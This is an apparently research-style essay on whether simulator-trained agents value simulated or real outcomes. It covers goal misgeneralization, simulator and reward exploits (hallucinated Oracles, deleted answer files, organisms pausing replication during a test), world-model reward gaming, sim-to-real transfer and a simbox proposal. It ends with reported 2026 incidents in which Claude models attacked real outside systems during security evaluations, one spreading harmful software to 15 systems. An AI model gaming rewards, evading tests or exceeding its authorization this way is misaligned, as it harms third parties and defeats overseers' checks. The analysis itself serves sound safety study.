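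Further training could also settle the goal if it includes situations in which the possible goals call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents with domain randomization in three simple grid worlds and found that the share of such levels needed varied. Agents learned the intended goal in one world when about 1% of levels distinguished it from the unintended one, but the other two worlds required around 10%.

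They also prove that training may not remove a wrong goal if few levels separate it from the intended one. Suppose that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and that the two goals require different behavior in a share α of the training levels. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no greater than ε, the agent can keep the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduce this risk with a second program that repeatedly chooses levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This works only if the program can find or create levels that separate the goals. No level in the crate simulator contains a real crate, so α is zero for the choice between simulated and real crates.

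The firm could continue training on real crates, but the robot's earlier training would still matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one colored shape and then, in many cases, a second one. The agents kept valuing features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. When the objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Real crates share most of their features with good simulated ones, so if the same pattern holds for the robot, training on real crates would strengthen its preference for crates in general and add little preference for real ones in particular.

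A more capable agent might settle the matter by thinking about it. In a 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski imagines people whose moral code rests on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy and who then learn that ghosts don't exist. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, discard every value they had explained in terms of ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. Demski suggests they might not trust their first reaction and would want to think carefully before choosing.

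A language-model agent that discovered its crates were simulated would have similar options. It could count both kinds of crate toward its goal, decide that the simulated ones had never been crates, or ask what it would have valued if it had known from the start. Its conclusion might depend on which arguments it considered first. A small robot policy can't reflect in this way, so only its existing dispositions and any further training could determine its goal.

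### Definite behavior from an unsettled goal

A critic might object that a robot facing a real crate will either stack it or not. Its parameters are fixed, so there is a fact about how it would act even before anyone runs the test. Calling its goal unsettled may only mean that people don't yet know what the goal is.

Brown and Young's results support this objection. They tested 108 agents on pairs of objects, including some with colors and shapes that had never appeared in training. Training did not require consistent preferences between such objects. But Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a single score for that agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Many of the agents trained by Ramanauskas and Şimşek also have a clear preference that a description of their training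 does not settle.

For small policies, the objection is mostly right about behavior. But a robot that stacks a real crate may not have noticed the difference from simulation, or may be acting out of habit, so its behavior doesn't show whether it values simulated or real outcomes. If an agent can reflect, its choice between simulated and real crates may depend on how it learns of the difference and what it concludes. Its current parameters may therefore determine how it would respond to each way of learning about the difference without determining a single preference.

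## What agents that exploit faults in simulators show

When a simulator works as intended, stacking a crate raises the reward, changes the simulator's record and does what the engineers wanted. A fault can let the robot earn the reward without doing what the engineers wanted. For example, pressing a simulated crate hard into the floor might make the collision code throw it into the air, and from the right angle it would land on a pallet. The robot would get its point for a movement that would smash a real crate. If training produces a robot that does this every time, one possible explanation is that the robot wants points and does not care about crates.

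Researchers have recorded cases like this since the 1990s, and training in learned world models has produced new ones. These cases show that policies follow what the simulator computes rather than what its designers intended, but they rule out fewer of the four candidate goals than they seem to.

### Free energy and surfing on boxes

Many of the early cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of designs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from the researchers involved. Karl Sims, for example, bred virtual creatures made of blocks to swim in simulated water. The simulator calculated their motion in small time steps, and its errors built up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting errors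 gave them extra energy and drove them along at unrealistic speeds. Other creatures, bred to jump, knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney's team evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the robots sank into the ground between steps. The force that the simulator applied to push them out made them vibrate across the floor.

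Trained neural networks find such faults too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls, with no reward for touching the objects. After about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add that the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and out of the game.

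These exploits don't show whether an agent has a reward goal or a simulator goal, because the reward matched the simulator's state in each case. The jumping creatures were high above the simulated ground, and the seekers did reach the hiders. The exploits are also consistent with a shared-kind goal, since a crate that a collision error throws onto a pallet is still a simulated crate on a pallet. Even a robot with a real-only goal might exploit the collision error if it mistook the simulated warehouse for a real one, or if it wanted a high score so that engineers would install it in a real warehouse.

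The exploits do rule out any goal that includes the designers' unstated conditions, such as the goal of getting crates onto pallets by lifting them. In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, the exploit adds new states to those the agent visited in training. This removes every reward function that ranks the exploit below ordinary stacking from the training-compatible goal set, but leaves the functions for all the other goals.

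### Rewards for things that did not happen

Other faults are in the program that checks for success. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI trained to play the building game Minecraft, first by imitating videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears there even though the player has not crafted it. The game does not record that the player crafted anything, and the item is useless. The reward program counted the item anyway, and the agent learned to collect reward this way.

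A similar case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which one task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. An agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40% while staying on the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. Every monster's appearance then kept changing at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward program, which checked only appearances, counted the task as done.

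These cases are more informative than the physics exploits because in them the reward doesn't match the game's underlying state. The table shows whether each kind of fault would directly serve the crate robot's possible goals in training.

| Fault | Reward goal | Simulator goal | Shared-kind goal | Real-only goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision error throws a simulated crate onto a pallet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
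| The reward program counts a crate that only appears to be on a pallet | Yes | No | No | No |

The phantom items are therefore evidence against a goal about crafted items, and the false Oracle is evidence against a goal about the Oracle. Neither establishes that the agent's goal was reward. The picture of an item in the inventory is also a state of the simulator, and the Minecraft agent may have had a goal about that picture. An agent might also use either exploit as a means to something else, but it would have to understand its own training better than these game-playing agents probably did.

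### An agent trained inside a learned game

The best-known experiment on a faulty learned simulator, from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed picture and whether the player would die. These predictions made a playable imitation of the game. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that survived as long as possible in the imitation, and tested it in the actual game.

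In early runs, the controller moved in ways that stopped the imaginary monsters from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Nothing like this is possible in Doom. It worked so well partly because the controller received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory.

A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and averaged each one's score over 100 trials in the actual game.

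| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the actual game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

In the actual game, the controllers trained in the two most predictable models scored slightly below random play, which scores 210. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, and at a temperature of 1.15 the controller scored higher in the actual game than in training. Domain randomization works in a similar way.

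The difference between the two scores measures how much the model's errors helped the controller, but it overstates how much the controller did to exploit them. At a temperature of 0.10, the imaginary monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum, so the search did little to select for controllers that dodged fireballs or prevented them. The early runs with the vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the controller's own movements made the fireballs vanish.

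The experiment provides even less evidence about goals than the Minecraft case does. The reward was the number of steps before the model predicted death, and the model's prediction was also the only record of whether the player had died. A controller trying to stay alive in the model would therefore have behaved identically to one trying to get a high score.

### Learned simulators since 2025

World models have improved greatly since then. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), an agent called Dreamer 4 trained only inside a learned model of Minecraft, then obtained diamonds in the actual game, which takes a long series of steps. The learned model was evidently accurate enough for that task.

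Current models still make many mistakes. In *PAN 2*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested six models that generate a video of what would follow from an instruction. The best model carried out 75.1% of the steps in multi-step plans correctly, but got every step right in only 34.0% of plans.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem never disappears completely. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when T describes how the world responds to actions. A learned model T′ is exploitable if there are two policies for which

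J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π),

so that the better policy in the actual world looks worse in the model. If the available policies include every small adjustment to some policy, such a pair exists for any model that does not rank all of them exactly as the world does. (The proof sets aside cases where every policy earns the same.)

The proof does not show that training will find such a pair or that the mistake will be large. The size of the mistake depends on how far ahead rewards matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the model's and the world's probabilities for the outcome of any one step. The model and the world can't favor opposite policies by more than ε each as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

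H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If a model's probabilities are off by at most 0.001 and engineers will tolerate a mistake worth one point, H is about 33 steps. A warehouse robot may need far more to fill a pallet.

The same work also shows that whenever a faulty model leads to the wrong choice between two policies, some faulty reward function would lead to the same choice in a perfectly accurate model. So if a robot follows the worse policy in a real warehouse, an observer can't tell from that choice alone whether the robot has the right goal and learned the wrong physics, or the reverse.

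In *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a robot's policy trains on video generated by a model that predicts what the robot's camera would see. Success in the generated video could keep rising while success in the test environment, LIBERO, which is itself a simulator, lagged behind. Jiang and colleagues then updated the video model with 1,000 recordings of the improved policy, in addition to 1,500 of the original one. The final policy succeeded in 82.5% of trials on two sets of tasks, compared with 77.5% when all 2,500 recordings came from the original policy.

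The policy had evidently moved into situations that the model predicted badly. It may have done so because the model's errors increased its reward, or only because its behavior changed as it learned. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a remedy that works in either case, which is to estimate how reliable each imagined episode is and give unreliable ones less weight in training.

### When the model also decides what counts as success

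A hand-written simulator stores its state separately from the reward it computes, so engineers can compare the two, as they did with the phantom items in Minecraft. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that such a simulator has an explicit state, while the state of a learned world model is only implicit. In a learned model, nobody can look up whether an imagined crate is on an imagined pallet. A person or a program has to judge this from the picture, and in current practice another network often does so.

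Jiang and colleagues apply a small classifier to each imagined picture and give a reward if it puts the probability of success at 0.5 or more. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to judge from the whole imagined episode whether the robot completed the task. The episode counts as a success only if the model's probability of "yes" is above a threshold, which engineers can raise to make the test stricter.

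With a separate judge, the crate robot could get an undeserved point in two ways. The world model might show the crate landing on the pallet after a grip that would drop a real one, or it might correctly show the crate on the floor while the judge wrongly scores this as a success. Both errors serve a reward goal, but only the first also serves a simulator goal. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats the two errors as separate terms and works out how to divide a fixed budget of training data between the world model and the judge.

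Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained the video generator itself to produce clips that the judge would score highly. The generator drifted toward clips whose faults the judge missed. In some high-scoring clips, blur or shadow hid physical defects. In others, hardly anything moved, so there was little to get wrong.

The two errors are harder to separate when a single network predicts both what happens and whether it counts as success. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, studied this arrangement with language-model agents that search a simulated online shop for a product and buy it. The world model generates each new web page and predicts whether the purchase meets every requirement. The agent receives this prediction as its reward. After 120 training updates, an agent trained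 this way succeeded in 51.5% of 200 test tasks in the actual shop program, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained in that program.

Mao and colleagues then replayed the agents' actions in the shop program to check the world model's predictions. After 30 updates, the world model counted 37 of 1,024 attempts as successes although the purchase was wrong. After 75 updates, there were 131 of these false successes. False failures stayed between 8 and 12.

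This imbalance suggests that training favored errors that increased the agent's reward. If the agent had only been wandering into unfamiliar situations, both kinds of error would probably have grown. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a world model may be too optimistic about anything unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues point out that robot world models are trained mostly on successful demonstrations, with few failures. In a text-based household game, Mao and colleagues instead found more false failures than false successes.

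The training method also affects how strongly an error pulls on the policy. It compares eight attempts at the same task and gives each one a score, called its advantage, of

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts fail, they are equally long, and the world model wrongly counts one as a success. That attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38, so the update strongly favors whatever was different about it. If the model wrongly counts all eight as successes, every advantage is zero and the update favors none of them. An exploit therefore gains most while it is rare, and gains nothing from a group in which every attempt uses it.

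Mao and colleagues continued training one agent on simulated pages in two separate runs. It reached 51.0% with predicted rewards and 60.0% with rewards from the shop program. Correcting only the rewards helped even though the agent never saw an accurate page, so a good part of the harm came through the reward.

Changing the reward during training changes which policy results, whatever that policy's goal is, so a different policy doesn't show that the agent had a reward goal. Distinguishing a simulator goal from a reward goal would require cases where the imagined page shows the wrong product but the same network still predicts success. The replays can't identify these cases because they compare the predicted success with the actual shop, not with the imagined page.

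### Exploits as search results

A more basic objection to inferring an agent's goals from its exploits is that training can produce exploits without the agent wanting anything or representing the fault. Training tries many behaviors and keeps those that score well. If the simulator has a fault that raises the score, some behavior will eventually trigger it, and training will keep that behavior.

Several of the cases fit this description well. Lehman and colleagues stress that evolution has no foresight. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had only 1,088 parameters and computed each action as a weighted sum of its inputs. A group of NetHack agents farmed points near the start of the game, and Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

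Even behavior that looks like wireheading can arise this way. GenProg, which uses evolution to repair faulty programs, scored candidates in one experiment by comparing their output with files containing the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and its competitors perfect scores. In another experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than their parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during it. A person who did either would have a motive, but these were short programs that random changes had produced.

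Which exploits an agent learns also depends on which behaviors it happens to try in training. Earlier NetHack agents could have fooled the same reward program, but they never found the trick with the yellow mold. In Minecraft, the agent that learned to collect phantom items had first imitated human play of every kind. A version that had imitated only the opening minutes of games, in which people reliably make simple tools, did not learn to do this. Both Minecraft agents had the same reward, so the difference came from their starting habits.

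This objection is right about evolved creatures and small controllers, but a policy that stacks crates properly also came from a search that kept what scored well. If that means exploits are no evidence of goals, then good performance is no evidence of goals either, and a firm can't take comfort from it. Exploits still help predict which goals can survive training. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, a cognitive pattern that leads an agent away from a high-scoring exploit loses influence to one that leads toward it, whether or not either pattern is a goal.

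An exploit also can't show what an agent would do if it understood that it was exploiting a fault. The surfing seekers had experienced only the simulator's physics, which let agents ride boxes, so they couldn't have known that surfing was a cheat and climbing a ramp was not.

Suppose engineers could explain to the crate robot that using the collision error to throw crates works only in the simulator and would break real ones. A robot with a reward goal would have no reason to stop as long as it kept earning points. A robot with a shared-kind goal would have no reason to stop either, because the simulated crates would still end up on their pallets. The explanation would give that robot a reason to act differently only when it had to lift a real crate.

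## What transfer from simulators to real machines shows

If a policy that has handled only simulated crates goes on to stack real ones, its goal may have covered real crates all along. Engineers have moved many policies from simulators to real machines, but how far the results support this interpretation depends on why some policies transfer and others fail.

### The reality gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. For physics, they define it as

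G = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a) ) ],

where T gives the probabilities of what happens next after action a in state s, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the average runs over the states and actions that occur on the real machine. A similar formula compares what the sensors report. The performance gap is the difference between the total reward that one policy can expect in simulation and in reality.

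The reality gap has many causes. Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, but cardboard crates sag and a robot's own arm bends under load. Simulators simplify friction and contact to save computing time, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality. They rarely model the drop in battery voltage when the motors work hard, which makes the real motors weaker than the simulated ones. Parts wear out, and people in a warehouse move in ways that simulated people do not. A policy may also rely on a fault in the simulator, like the collision error that throws crates onto pallets.

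No simulator can remove all these differences, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to. A policy transfers if its success doesn't depend on them. (A small performance gap is not enough by itself, since a robot that never moves does equally badly in both places.)

### Methods that help a policy transfer

Domain randomization trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, so that the network might handle the real world as one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. It then located real objects to within 1.5 centimeters, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in a cluttered scene.

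For a policy, the aim is to find the π that maximizes

E[ J_ξ(π) ],

where ξ is one setting of the simulator's friction, weights, lighting and so on, J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected total reward in that setting, and the average runs over settings drawn at random. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that engineers usually calibrate the simulator to the real machine first, so that the random settings are likely to cover the real one.

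Suppose the crate robot presses on both sides of a crate that weighs 100 newtons. Friction holds the crate up if 2μN is at least 100, where N is the force on each side and μ is the coefficient of friction. In a simulator with μ fixed at 0.5, a force of 100 newtons is enough, and a robot penalized slightly for effort might settle on 110. If real crates have a μ of 0.4, it will drop every one. Now suppose that μ varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 during training. A force of 110 newtons holds the crate in only 61% of the settings, while 167 newtons holds it in all of them. As long as the penalty for effort is small, training favors the stronger grip, which also works on the real crates.

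A stronger grip might crush a fragile crate. A policy with a memory can avoid this by adapting online, starting with a gentle grip and tightening it when the crate starts to slip. Its memory then holds something like an estimate of the friction.

Another method penalizes behavior whose results the simulator probably predicts badly. Engineers can run several models of the same physics and replace the reward r with r − λu, where u measures how much the models disagree and λ sets the size of the penalty. If all five models predict that a lift will earn one point, u is zero and the lift is still worth one point. If only two of the five predict that a thrown crate will land on the pallet and earn the point, the average prediction is 0.4 points. Using the standard deviation, 0.49, as u and setting λ to 1 makes the throw worth −0.09. The method fails if every model has the same fault, because then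 they all agree.

### Results on real robots

Two well-known successes used these methods. In 2019 OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a single robot hand. The training program widened the range of random simulator settings as the policy improved, and the policy had a memory that let it adapt. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts, but in only 20% when the cube was as scrambled as possible. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues' drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They had trained its policy in a simulator corrected with measurements from real flights.

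By 2026 researchers had achieved much higher success rates on some tasks. In *RESET* (2026), a language model improved robot control programs over two to eight rounds of simulated trials. The finished programs then ran unchanged on four kinds of real robot, and 223 of 280 trials succeeded. In *SimRetract* (2026), a surgical robot takes over from the surgeon in holding a retractor, an instrument that keeps a wound open. The robot's policy, which learned only from simulated demonstrations, grasped the retractor in 90% of 50 real trials and also kept the wound open during the handover in 78%.

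The table compares success in simulation and on the real machine. For the surgical robot, success means grasping the retractor, and the mask is an input that marks the instrument in the camera image.

| Robot | Simulation | Real machine |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | 97% | 91% |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 84% | 33% |
| Surgical robot with mask | 94% | 90% |
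| Surgical robot without mask | 88% | 22% |

*RESET* also recreated the object layout of each real trial in the simulator and ran the same program there. For xTrainer, the simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials, but the robot succeeded in 91% of its real trials, so a simulator that always predicted success would have matched almost as often. The 90% match for ARX LIFT2 is stronger evidence that the simulator predicts real outcomes, because that robot succeeded in only 76% of its real trials.

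Humanoid robots remain harder, but some methods transfer better than the one that did poorly on the G1. In *HuGo* (2026), language models wrote control code for the same type of robot. The best program for one task succeeded in 14 of 15 real trials and the best for another in 10 of 15, although other programs that had done well in simulation succeeded less often on the real robot. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared training a humanoid on simulated and real demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations per task, the two approaches worked about equally well on the real robot, with success rates of 43.3% and 46.7%. With 800 simulated demonstrations per task, which are much cheaper to produce, the success rate rose to 66.7%. When the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the position of the table or the objects, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of trials, compared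 with 23% for one trained on 100 real demonstrations.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar worlds

An agent can also transfer from one virtual world to another. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built from its Gemini language model. The agent sees the screen, receives an instruction and operates a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it first on recordings of people playing games, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes.

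In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, the agent completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. People who had played other video games but never Minecraft succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the same tasks on their first attempts. The SIMA team cautions against too close a comparison, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

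The agent also followed instructions, particularly to go somewhere, in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. The team hopes such training will eventually help control physical robots, but did not test this.

The Gemini model helps to explain the result. When the team told the agent to find a campfire in ASKA, another game absent from its training, it approached something in the distance, identified it and reported finding a campfire. The earlier agent, which learned its language from the annotated games alone, had trouble recognizing campfires in a new visual style. However, Gemini models without the game training succeeded in only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks, even in the training games. The agent seems to have learned much of what a campfire is from pretraining, and how to reach one from game training.

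This is some evidence that an agent can bring broad concepts into a simulator instead of forming them there. It is weaker evidence about real campfires, because every campfire in the test was virtual. A goal that covered campfires in any computer-generated world but not real ones would have led to the same behavior.

### The invariance argument

Domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings during training, offers an argument that simulator-trained agents will have shared-kind goals. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes the method as a search for a representation that works across different environments. A representation that depends on the quirks of one simulator fails when the settings change, so training favors features that all the settings share. If the settings are varied enough, the real world will have those features too. Any goal the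 robot builds from them should then apply to real crates as well as simulated ones.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states the central step more exactly. Let o(x, e) be an observation that depends on a relevant property x, such as a crate's position, and an irrelevant one e, such as its color. Training minimizes the average error in predicting some label y over random values of x and e. If y doesn't depend on e, this encourages the network to make predictions that ignore e.

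The surgical robot's policy did nearly as well in simulation without the mask, so it must have relied on other features of the simulated images. Those features were evidently not good enough on the real robot. The eight versions of the system tested had success rates of 80% to 96% in simulation, but 22% to 90% in reality. Successful transfer is therefore good evidence that a policy relies on features shared by simulated and real objects.

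The inference from shared features to a shared-kind goal is weaker. Randomization can teach a policy to ignore only the properties it varies, and every crate in training is simulated. If every simulated crate has perfectly flat sides and no real crate does, the robot could learn to respond to flat sides without lowering its training score. Randomized training is therefore as consistent with a simulator goal as ordinary training is.

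The argument also applies only to properties that don't matter to the task. Friction affects how hard the robot should grip, so a policy with a memory does better if it can infer the friction level. Randomizing friction therefore trains the policy to tell environments apart, at least in ways that affect its task. If real crates slide differently from any simulated ones, such a policy might detect the difference better than one trained at a single friction level.

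Policies can also transfer more broadly than engineers intend. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports that a policy trained entirely on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 35% of real trials on average. The policy also approached, grasped and lifted a bottle, although its training tasks did not include bottles. This breadth is useful in a robot arm, but if the crate robot's features were as broad as "something the gripper can hold", a goal built from them would cover real crates along with toolboxes, fire extinguishers and anything else the gripper could hold.

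### What a successful transfer leaves open

None of these robots had to choose between a simulated success and a real one. The surgical robot could either grasp the real retractor or fail to. It could not restart its simulator and grasp a simulated retractor instead, so its 90% success rate is not evidence of which it would have preferred.

Transfer is stronger evidence when an agent can notice the move and act on it. Suppose a robot with a simulator goal notices with probability d that its crates are now real, and then stops stacking because it doesn't value real crates. If it doesn't notice, it stacks as well as a robot with a shared-kind goal. The robot with a shared-kind goal is then 1/(1 − d) times as likely to stack real crates as the robot with a simulator goal. This ratio is 10 if d is 90%, but only about 1.01 if d is 1%, in which case seeing a robot stack real crates should hardly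 change anyone's opinion about which goal it has.

Most of the policies that have transferred so far are probably near the bottom of this range, because there is no evidence that a network turning camera images into joint movements has any belief about whether its surroundings are real. The ratio could be much higher for a language-model agent, unless it would stack real crates for some other reason, such as being told to.

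A policy may also transfer without representing any goal. OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube, but a conventional algorithm worked out the sequence of turns. The policy trained in simulation received the next target as an input and moved the fingers to reach it, so it did not need to represent a solved cube.

The same is true of the programs that language models write for robots. A program for the crate robot might have it find the nearest brown box, grip it, lift it and lower it at given coordinates. The program could work perfectly in a real warehouse, and anyone who read it could confirm that it contained no preference between real and simulated crates. Any preference would belong to the model that wrote the program or the engineers who asked for it.

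General-purpose models have begun to control robots without an intermediate program. Dong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level robot commands in 2026, although frontier models are still worse at handling objects than at other tasks. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these models were trained on robot data. If such a model stacks real crates, it will be hard to tell whether it learned to do so from simulators, and so whether this is a case of transfer.

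### Testing for care in a simulated world

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has proposed using simulators to develop agents' values as well as their skills. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell (2022) calls the simulator a "simbox". Agents would grow up in it among other agents, in a world with primitive technology and perhaps magic. They would have no words for computers or simulations and would never learn that they were being watched.

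The agents start out seeking empowerment, or control over their future and a wide range of options. As they learn to predict what others want, their design gradually adds those predicted wants to their own goals. Cannell suggests finding the right part of a learned model by copying what the brain may do. A simple inborn circuit responds roughly when the more complex learned concept should, and the correlation between the two shows where to connect them.

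In the final test, one agent gains enough magical power to decide the fate of its world. It can sacrifice its own life to bring all the others back to life and empower them permanently, or it can rule forever to their detriment. Human judges score the choice, but the agents never see the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges.

An agent that suspected it was being tested would spoil the test. Cannell worries mainly about religion, because an agent that expects a reward in the afterlife for kindness has a selfish reason to be kind. The designers would therefore have to write belief systems without divine judgment, or with a judgment based on something other than kindness. Nobody could ask the agents whether simulated people matter as much as real ones, because the agents have to be kept ignorant of the outside world.

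Cannell's tests are meant to identify a design that reliably produces caring agents. Developers would then train a new agent of that design in the real world instead of releasing the simulated ones. This largely avoids the problem of whether a simulated agent's goals would extend to real people. But Cannell also suggests that developers could train early agents in a simulated world, find the circuit that represents others' wants, and build a pruned copy into later agents. The problem partly remains for that circuit because it would have learned from simulated villagers, and its success with real people would depend on the features they share with those villagers.

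One critic asked whether what an agent learns in a simbox would survive its leaving. Inside the simbox, minds are separate from matter, and no object in that world is the agent's brain. Outside, the agent would discover that it is a physical thing with a location, which other things can damage or change.

Cannell replies that people believed for much of history that mind and matter were separate, and that nobody is born knowing that their mind is a physical process. Cannell adds that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous could probably revise its beliefs when it saw the evidence, and that the plan does not require moving a simulated agent's memories, or the whole trained agent, into the real world.

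The first two replies concern beliefs, and an agent could revise its beliefs perfectly and still face an ontological crisis about whom it cares for. The last is better, but the simbox results would come only from agents that knew nothing about computers, developers or safety tests, while a new agent trained on real data would know about all of them. A design that produces kindness in agents with no idea that they are being watched might produce something else in an agent that has read about the simbox.

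*Blog post review* (2022), a largely sympathetic assessment, doubts that the simulated worlds would be large enough. A village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but not to show how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be on Earth. Cannell answers that simulating minds takes most of the compute, that training many agents in parallel is efficient anyway, and that video games already generate vast worlds with little compute. The reviewer was not convinced that this would supply enough capable agents.

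Cannell also proposes to approximate people's values by their empowerment, because an agent that gives people more options doesn't need to know exactly what they want. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks Cannell is on the right track about how inborn circuits find learned concepts. But these circuits are crude, and the one that makes babies look at faces seems to detect three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Byrnes warns that approximations tend to become inaccurate in new environments, and moving from a magical village to the modern world would be a very large change.

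Simulated people may pose the most serious difficulty. One example in the review is an AI that loves everything it classifies as human. With uploading, the copying of a person's mind onto a computer, such an AI might fill the world with beings that look like flourishing humans but lack something essential. Cannell thinks later simboxes could include magical equivalents of uploading, and is fairly optimistic that the problem can be solved.

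A shared-kind goal, which counts simulated and real crates alike, is what the warehouse firm wants, or close to it. The same breadth could be dangerous in an agent that cares about people. If an agent learned to care in a simbox and counted simulated villagers and real people equally, it might find that running a billion contented villagers takes far fewer resources than helping anyone outside the simulation.

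## How language-model agents act when they take real systems for simulated ones

Unlike a small robot policy, a language-model agent can reason in words about whether its surroundings are real. In 2026 several such agents broke into real systems, usually after writing that the systems were simulated or part of an exercise. If they believed what they wrote, they may have cared about real harm but not realized they could cause it. Later investigations give reasons to doubt this explanation, though more for some models than for others.

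### Four incidents and a retraction

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret information, the flag. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack.

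| Model | What its reasoning mostly said about the real systems | How the incident ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognized a real company | It stopped attacking that company |
| Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It used up its budget of text |

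The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. Anthropic considers the most worrying incident to be the one in which Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to the faulty setup. Security exercises often include realistic details, so realism alone is not clear evidence that a target is real. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they falsely believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this account in September, after finding that the models' reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated.

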